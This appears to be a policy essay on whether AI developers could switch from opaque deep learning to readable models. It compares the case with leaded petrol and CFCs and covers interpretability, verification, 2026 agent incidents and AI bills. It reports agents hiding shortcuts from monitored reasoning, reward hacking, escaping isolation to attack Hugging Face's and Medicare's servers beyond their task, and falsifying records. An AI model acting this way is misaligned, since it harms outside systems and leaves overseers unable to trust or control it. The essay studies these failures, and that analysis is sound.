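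The paper's main theorem is that, under its assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Suppose, for example, that a disaster would require the predictor to understate the danger in 20 separate answers. If its errors were unrelated and equally likely to go either way, all 20 would be understatements about one time in a million. Anything that pushed the errors in the same direction would make this far more likely. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training does not do this, but their argument depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are.

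The theorem also measures safety against the best estimate anyone could make from the data, and that estimate may be wrong. A Scientist AI trained on the lead research of 1960 would have recorded Robert Kehoe's safe threshold as Kehoe's claim. But most of the published evidence came from his own laboratory, so even without any dishonesty or hidden goal, the system might still have rated the claim as probably true.

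LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems that use the predictor to act. The nonprofit also says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of predictions, but the design rules out training a system to carry out tasks by rewarding it for results in the world, which is how companies train many of their agents. LawZero would instead use separate code that people can audit to carry out tasks, and nobody knows yet how well that would work.

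The design has no measured performance to compare with that of the leading systems. The paper states what the sorting software has to do but gives no complete method for doing it, and LawZero is proposing experiments to test the assumptions. The design would also still be partly opaque. The Explainer's statements might show a user much of the reasoning behind an answer, but their probabilities would come from a network of learned weights. LawZero expects one early use to be monitoring other companies' AI systems, which would not change those systems.

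### Checking the result instead of the model

People don't need to understand a model if they can check what it produces. *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) bases a general proposal on this idea. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model.

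For example, an opaque network might keep the frequency of a power grid at 50 hertz. If the grid's deviation from 50 hertz is *x* and the network's correction is *u*, then in a very simple world model the deviation one second later is *x* − *u*. If the verifier proves that the correction is always between 10% and 190% of the deviation, then the deviation shrinks by at least 10% every second, and an error of 0.5 hertz falls below 0.05 hertz within 22 seconds. The proof covers every deviation up to 0.5 hertz, including ones that nobody has tested, and it doesn't require anyone to know how the network works.

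But the proof covers only what the equation describes. If a storm brings down a power line, the deviation no longer follows *x* − *u*, and the power may fail even though the proof is still correct. Similarly, a proof in 1930 that CFCs did not burn or poison people would have been correct, but it would not have covered damage to the ozone layer, which no specification at the time mentioned.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on such proofs since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI program. The agency originally hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks their output.

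In November 2025 ARIA was about to choose a team to develop specialized AI for the program, but it dropped that part of the plan. Dalrymple, who was then in charge, thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth selecting. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary leading models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA put the money into tools that any model could use.

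*Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 thesis by its new director, Ammann, puts the amount at £18 million. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It no longer depends on persuading AI companies to change how they build or release their models.

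Security is a sensible place to start because researchers have already used proofs to secure software on a small scale. An earlier DARPA program used software with mathematical proofs of correctness, including an operating-system core called seL4. The software withstood sustained attacks by hired experts, even on a helicopter that carries people. Writing such proofs by hand becomes much harder as programs grow, and ARIA hopes AI can do most of this work. Dalrymple suggests a firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration. A proof checker would also be harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a model can pass 50 tests by storing the 50 expected answers, while a proof has to cover every case.

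Ammann accepts that people still have to trust the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs, and that they will rely on these more as AI produces more proofs. ARIA is therefore funding tools that search for overlooked cases, and monitors that raise an alarm when the real world stops matching the world model. Someone who receives a proof also needs to know that it applies to the version of the system they are running.

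This approach can use the most capable models available and still give strong assurance when people can state exactly what they want, as in mathematics and some software. It is much less useful for most of what people ask chatbots to do, because nobody has written a specification for sound medical advice or for a conversation that does not manipulate the user.

### Reading the models that already exist

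The easiest way to learn what an opaque model is doing is to read what it writes. Many models produce pages of reasoning before they answer, and these pages sometimes include references to cheating. For example, when a model has to write a program, its reasoning may include the option of just returning whatever the tests expect. A developer who sees this will be tempted to penalize the model for it.

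Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a small training run, not part of any released model, did so. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

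In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. It was one small run, but any readable part of a model, including Steerling's concepts, may stop reflecting what the model does once training rewards how that part looks.

Written reasoning may become less useful even if developers don't interfere with it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Developers therefore have more reason to look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works.

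Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a model works, by splitting it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. In December 2026 it announced that it was concentrating on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because a full account had proved difficult. Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier. Two leading teams have put off the goal that would have made deep learning models understandable after training, and are working on partial tools instead.

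One of these tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses two copies of a language model to translate activations into sentences. The first copy writes a description of the activations, and the second tries to recreate them from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for recreating them accurately, so a description that leaves out something important will usually score badly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so.

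This training does not require the descriptions to be true, and the team used other methods to confirm its findings. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

Other researchers think the models were never as unreadable as people believed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes a common theory that a network with too few neurons, its basic units, packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata looked at neurons in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model. Counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, about 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related ones, and only 2 to 4% made no sense yet. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model.

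Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons on a practical task, detecting harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labeled examples.

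Someone who understands 97% of a model's neurons may still be unable to explain a particular behavior. If the behavior depends on 50 neurons picked at random, the chance that they understand all 50 is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that interpretability tools can demonstrate that a model has unwanted goals, but he adds that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Finding a hidden goal gives an auditor a strong reason to stop a release, but an auditor who finds nothing may have missed the few neurons that mattered.

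## Whether the conditions for a switch hold in AI

Better audits might not have prevented the best-documented AI accidents of 2026. The agents involved wrote out what they were doing, and the company running them still didn't stop them in time. The accidents are good evidence that AI agents can harm outsiders, but weaker evidence against opaque models in particular.

### The agent incidents of 2026

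In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

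The company traced part of this behavior to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden library, copied it and got a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

The agents then had a reason to cheat on ExploitGym, because no model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks and some are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They could already generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had done it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

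A smaller incident took place in Australia on 19 June. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from a government institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company had noted the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs, but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. The prime minister criticized OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

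Opacity probably did not cause the Hugging Face attack. A readable model would have faced the same impossible tasks and the same flaws in the package store. If training had rewarded it for copying answers, it would probably have learned to copy them too. The agents also stated their plans explicitly in their written reasoning, and METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their task.

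Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the company's network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the package store, so they took it offline. They resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

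But opacity did make the danger harder to foresee. OpenAI could not tell from the finished model's weights that it had learned to get around obstacles by any available route. The company measured the trend only after the attack, by reviewing training records. If the model had been readable, someone with time to look might have found the habit earlier. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in which the agents explained themselves in words, but the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI systems they considered often unreliable.

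Researchers in Turin used isotopes to estimate how much of the lead in people's blood came from petrol. In a comparable AI experiment, researchers would train a readable agent and an opaque one of equal ability on the same flawed tasks, then count how often each cheated and how often developers caught it beforehand. Nobody can run this experiment with leading agents yet, because no readable agent is as capable. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behavior, so the only detailed account comes from OpenAI. METR wants companies to investigate that question after serious incidents, and has documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

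### A developer's costs and gains

Maple and Oak are imaginary AI companies. Maple sells general-purpose agents and earns $40 billion a year. Oak sells banks a model that uses a table of facts, such as income and past debts, to predict whether a borrower will repay. The figures are also invented. They are in millions of dollars over three years and use the same terms as the refrigerator makers' decision.

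| | Maple | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost (C) | 2,000 | 3 |
| Substitute premium (S) | 60,000 | 0 |
| Harm the firm bears (H) | 500 | 1 |
| Penalty for staying (P) | 0 | 2 |
| Commercial gain (G) | 3,000 | 2 |
| Firm's balance if it switches | −58,500 | +2 |

Maple's switching cost is small for a company of its size. It trains a new model every few months anyway. Its customers send text and get text back, so they would not have to change anything to use a readable model that did the same work. AI also makes engineering cheaper, as the rewrite of Bun showed, so the switching cost may fall further.

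Whether Maple gains by switching depends mainly on the substitute premium, S. No readable model can do most of what Maple's customers pay for, so the example assumes that Maple would lose half of its sales to competitors if it switched. If research reduced S to zero, Maple would gain $1.5 billion by switching, even without any law.

The harm Maple bears is real but limited. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all work on the research model mainly responsible and on models derived from it. But Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in, and Australian officials with the one at Medicare. A developer can also reduce H without changing its method. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software it uses with ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. These measures cost much less than a new foundation, but the result is for a kind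 of attack OpenAI already knew about.

Maple faces no penalty for opacity. Using an opaque model does not break the European Union's AI Act, and the Act's fines would be too small to make Maple switch even if it did. Developers of general-purpose models that break the Act's rules can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For Maple that would be $1.2 billion a year, or $3.6 billion over three years, while a penalty would have to exceed $58.5 billion to make it switch.

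A law that made every developer switch at once would reduce Maple's loss, because its customers could not move to a more capable opaque model. If S fell to $30 billion, Maple would still be $28.5 billion worse off, since customers would buy less of a less capable product. A CFC ban was much easier for manufacturers to accept, because their refrigerators cooled as well as before.

### AI and the four older cases

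| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Unsafe languages | Insecure protocols | Opaque deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof of harm** | Strong, but mostly after the first limits | Theory first, cause confirmed in 1987 | Counts of flaws | Known attacks | Agents have done harm, but opacity's part is unproven |
| **Substitute that does the same job** | Yes for cars, not yet for all aircraft | Yes for most uses | Yes for most new code | Yes | Only for tables of data |
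| **Strong firm that gains** | Some large refiners | DuPont | Google | Browser makers for HTTPS, few for DNSSEC | None among the leading developers |
| **Outsiders can check compliance** | Yes, by testing fuel | Yes, partly from air samples | Only if the code is public | Yes, by connecting | Hardly, without the developer's help |
| **Time to replace the old stock** | As long as cars last | Decades for foam and cooling equipment | Decades, though old code gets safer | Years, or longer where nobody updates | Months for leading models, but published weights can last indefinitely |
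| **Everyone must move together** | No, but fuel and cars had to match | No, but outsiders could take the business | No | Usually | No, but the first to move loses customers |

AI compares best with these industries in how quickly it replaces old products. A car bought in 1974 might burn leaded petrol for fifteen years, while leading AI companies replace their main models within months and run them on their own computers. A company with a good readable model could therefore move nearly all its customers to it quickly. Published weights are the exception, because they don't wear out and nobody can recall the copies.

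Regulators would also have to deal with only a handful of leading developers, compared with the 250 refineries whose reports the EPA expected to handle. But this helps only if the developers' governments agree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States required a method that set its developers back by more than that, China would take the lead unless it adopted the same rule. American officials would therefore want a treaty before imposing such a rule, and Chinese officials would want proof that the Americans were complying.

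The lack of a substitute is a more basic problem. Chemists could remove the chlorine from CFCs and still have a refrigerant, but in deep learning a model's abilities and its opacity both come from the learned weights.

AI has already replaced its foundation once. In *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, from Issues in Science and Technology, the historian Xiaochang Li describes how IBM researchers in the 1970s gave up hand-written rules about language and programmed computers to predict likely words from examples. Much of their text came from a federal antitrust case against IBM. The company had typed over 100,000 pages of testimony, about 100 million words, onto punched cards for the case. The new method worked better, and other fields copied it.

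Li argues that this change was not inevitable, and that some of the method's harms are inherent because it predicts results without describing what produces them. Li thinks machine learning may be unsuitable for some purposes. That is a good argument for choosing methods case by case, but the same history suggests that a less capable method will not spread on its own. The statistical approach had a negative substitute premium, while most readable models available today have a positive one.

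Companies have also invested heavily in the present method. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, according to Xinhua, and about 93% of it came from data centers. That quarter's data-center revenue was about 27 times what the Montreal Protocol's fund had approved for projects over three decades. Revenue overstates the obstacle, though, because developers could train readable models on the same chips, even if today's chips gain little from models with few connections. The investment is an obstacle mainly because investors expect to earn it back from capable models and will lobby against rules that threaten this.

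#### Defining and checking a ban

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a paper on how governments should organize their AI meetings, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its clearly defined scope. A customs laboratory can identify CFC-12, one of the chemicals the protocol restricts, by its chemical formula. Nobody has a comparable test for opacity. People can follow a neural circuit with 12 parts, but they may not be able to follow a mathematical formula with 10,000 hand-picked terms. A ban on neural networks would therefore cover harmless software and miss some unreadable formulas. A ban on models that people "cannot understand" would leave courts to decide which people, and how much they must understand.

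Computing power is easier to measure, and Finke assumes that a treaty would limit how much of it developers may use to train a model. Such a limit would restrict the size of models but would not require developers to make them readable. Developers could still make progress by improving their data and algorithms.

Checking compliance would also be difficult. Scientists could trace illegal CFC-11 with measurements taken in neighboring countries, without permission from any factory. But METR's investigators needed an invitation to OpenAI, where they spent six days. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators could not run the main model involved. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained records that the agents had falsified, though all the cases they noticed were small tests.

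### The argument over the ozone treaty

Several writers have used the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs to support a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, with an exception for one international body. It calls HFCs safer but doesn't mention their effect on the climate. The proposal would decide who may build advanced models without specifying what method they use.

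Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode with the ozone scientist Susan Solomon, also discusses the treaty's lessons for AI. China and India did not join the treaty until the 1990s, although the episode's summary says all 198 members signed in Montreal two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. The correct history is more encouraging for AI, because it means a treaty can start before every important country has joined.

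*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists three conditions that helped the ozone treaty: scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternative technologies, and financial arrangements for those who would lose out. It suggests similar cooperation on AI safety, but notes that AI develops faster, involves more diverse organizations and has more immediate effects on competition. Money could help with the third condition and fund research on the second, but paying a country to adopt a substitute works only once one exists.

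Tom Dlal, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks people should stop treating the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for much harder problems such as AI, because the industry it regulated was concentrated, had few factories, and could replace the chemicals very easily. A reply points out that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of leading developers in one country, but does not address his point about substitutes.

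Replacing CFCs also looked much harder beforehand than it does now. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* disputes the claim that alternatives were known and available before the controls. It argues that the treaty pushed companies toward goals they could not meet at first, while exemptions allowed small amounts for essential uses that had no alternative. The exemptions had time limits, and an impartial technical body reviewed them. DuPont's experience supports this account, since the company dropped its research on substitutes when the threat of regulation faded and revived it when the threat returned.

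A deadline for replacing leading AI models might work even though nobody has a readable substitute for them. But when governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, chemists already knew which molecules to test as replacements, and HCFC-22 was on sale. Nobody has an equivalent list of candidates for general-purpose AI, so a deadline could lead to a long series of exemptions.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas looked at a wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). For example, most of the roughly 31 to 38 countries that considered or began nuclear weapons programs gave them up, and the United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas argues that people underestimate how often such restraint has happened because weapons that were never built leave little trace. Some of his examples are doubtful. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought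 petrol cars were more masculine, but the electric cars' short range is at least as good an explanation.

In several past cases of restraint, the technology needed long development with no profitable products along the way, one institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. Maas found these conditions absent or weaker in AI and does not conclude that restraint would be easy. Companies have since found many profitable uses for AI, so the first condition is further from being met than it was in 2022. Public dislike may be growing. A poll for the news site Transformer in late 2026 found that voters wanted the next American president to support a slowdown.

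Most comparisons in this field are to nuclear weapons and international agencies rather than industrial substitutes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such work, notes that AI has produced no consensus like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Giving up a weapon or slowing its spread also differs from changing how an industry makes a product that people will go on using. Petrol and refrigerants are imperfect precedents for that kind of change, but better ones than nuclear weapons.

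### What laws and bills would require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to favoring readable models. It requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers or rank job applicants, to ensure that users can interpret the results. People can also ask for an explanation when such a system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. These rules make a readable model somewhat more attractive but don't require one. A company can probably satisfy them with an opaque model and an explanation produced afterwards. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act requires tests, measures to reduce serious risks, and incident reports.

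American proposals concentrate on testing as well. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main ones before Congress in early December:

- The **FRONTIER Act** would rely on independent organizations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July version called for published model descriptions, risk plans, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
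- The **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow.

None of the three would require a different method. The SAFE AI Act would change how companies work the most, since the government could demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" during development. But most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, long enough for developers to replace their leading models several times. According to a summary by Rep. Obernolte's office, an earlier House draft mentions interpretability only as one of the subjects on which a federal center would write voluntary guidelines.

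Other proposals differ mainly in how strict they are. In September, senators were preparing or promoting a "kill switch" bill, a ban on superintelligence and a separate safety bill, none of which had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The same month, in a letter published by ARI (2026), safety and consumer groups asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, but not for readable models. Environmental groups, by contrast, had campaigned to end the use of CFCs.

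OpenAI has proposed federal rules that would adopt parts of several state laws and then override the states. The proposal came out in June, the same week that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, met congressional leaders (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). A single set of national rules could save OpenAI money but would not give it a market for a new kind of model, whereas DuPont hoped to gain a market for new refrigerants.

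Rules about results can still force a change of method. The Clean Air Act's emission limits pushed carmakers to adopt catalytic converters, which led to the switch to unleaded petrol. A safety standard that opaque models could not meet would put the same kind of pressure on AI developers.

Measuring the result is difficult. An inspector can test a car's exhaust in minutes, but to be 95% confident that an agent breaks out of its test environment less than once in a million runs, testers would need about 3 million runs without a breakout. Those runs would also have to resemble real use, since OpenAI's hundredfold difference suggests that the setup matters a lot. A developer could therefore pass the test honestly and still release a dangerous agent.

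Liability avoids part of this problem, because courts would look at harm that had already happened. Liability would raise P by the damages a developer expected to avoid by switching. If a readable model reduced Maple's expected damages from $400 million to $100 million a year, the saving would be $900 million over three years. That could pay for better monitoring, but it is far too little to offset a $60 billion loss of sales.

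One idea in Finke's paper would directly reward work on a different method. Under a treaty limiting computing power, governments could ask a panel of experts to define what would make larger models safe enough to allow. Finke suggests that the panel might ask for progress on AI with mathematical guarantees. One way to provide these would be to extract a readable program from a trained model and prove that the program meets safety requirements. Developers would have a commercial reason to fund this work, since it would let them train larger models. They would also have a reason to argue for an easy test, so Finke wants the condition to reflect the real risk even when companies look for the easiest way to meet it.

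### Narrower switches that already make sense

For many predictions from tables of data, readable models are about as accurate as opaque ones, as Cynthia Rudin found with arrest records, so switching to them requires no technical breakthrough. It requires no treaty either, because a bank can adopt a readable model without waiting for other banks. The bank can compare the two models on past loans before it switches, and a regulator can read the new one. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires American lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and a readable model shows which reasons actually determined the decision.

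The seller is often the obstacle to a switch. A company that sells a secret score earns money because customers cannot copy it, so publishing a short set of rules would make its G negative. Buyers have more to gain, and a court or hospital could refuse to buy an opaque model unless the seller showed that the model clearly outperformed the best readable one.

Rudin suggested a similar legal rule in 2019, that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should use an opaque model when a readable one performs as well. The rule avoids most of the problem of defining a ban, because it covers particular decisions and compares two models on the same data. Regulators could grant exemptions for opaque models as the Montreal Protocol did for essential uses, with expiry dates and review by an independent panel. Fewer exemptions would remain as readable methods improved.

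Such a rule needs somebody to look for the readable model, and a company that wants to keep its opaque one has little reason to search hard. Rudin also proposed a milder rule that would make companies report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Regulators could go further and let outside researchers try to match the opaque model's accuracy with a readable one, with privacy protections for the people in the data.

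Some organizations could also use an opaque model to write a readable program, then run only the program. Suppose an insurer receives a million simple claims a year. If a language model judges each one, checking 1% of its decisions for six minutes each takes staff 1,000 hours a year and leaves the other 99% unchecked. If the model instead writes 200 rules, experts can check all of them in 400 hours, at two hours per rule. The rules stay the same until somebody changes them. People would still have to handle unusual claims, and the insurer would need to test the program on past cases because rules that look sensible can be unfair in combination.

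Proofs are also an option for some control systems, such as one that keeps a power grid's frequency steady. The operator loses little performance, and a failure would be expensive enough to justify the extra work. This is only a partial switch, because the controller remains opaque.

General-purpose chatbots and agents do not pass the same test. Their users want them to handle requests nobody planned for, so there is no fixed table of data and usually no complete specification. A company can still restrict what an agent does. For instance, an agent that only needs to look up medical spending could send its requests through a short, readable program that allows only searches of published statistics. The agent would still be opaque, but it would have fewer ways to break into a government portal.
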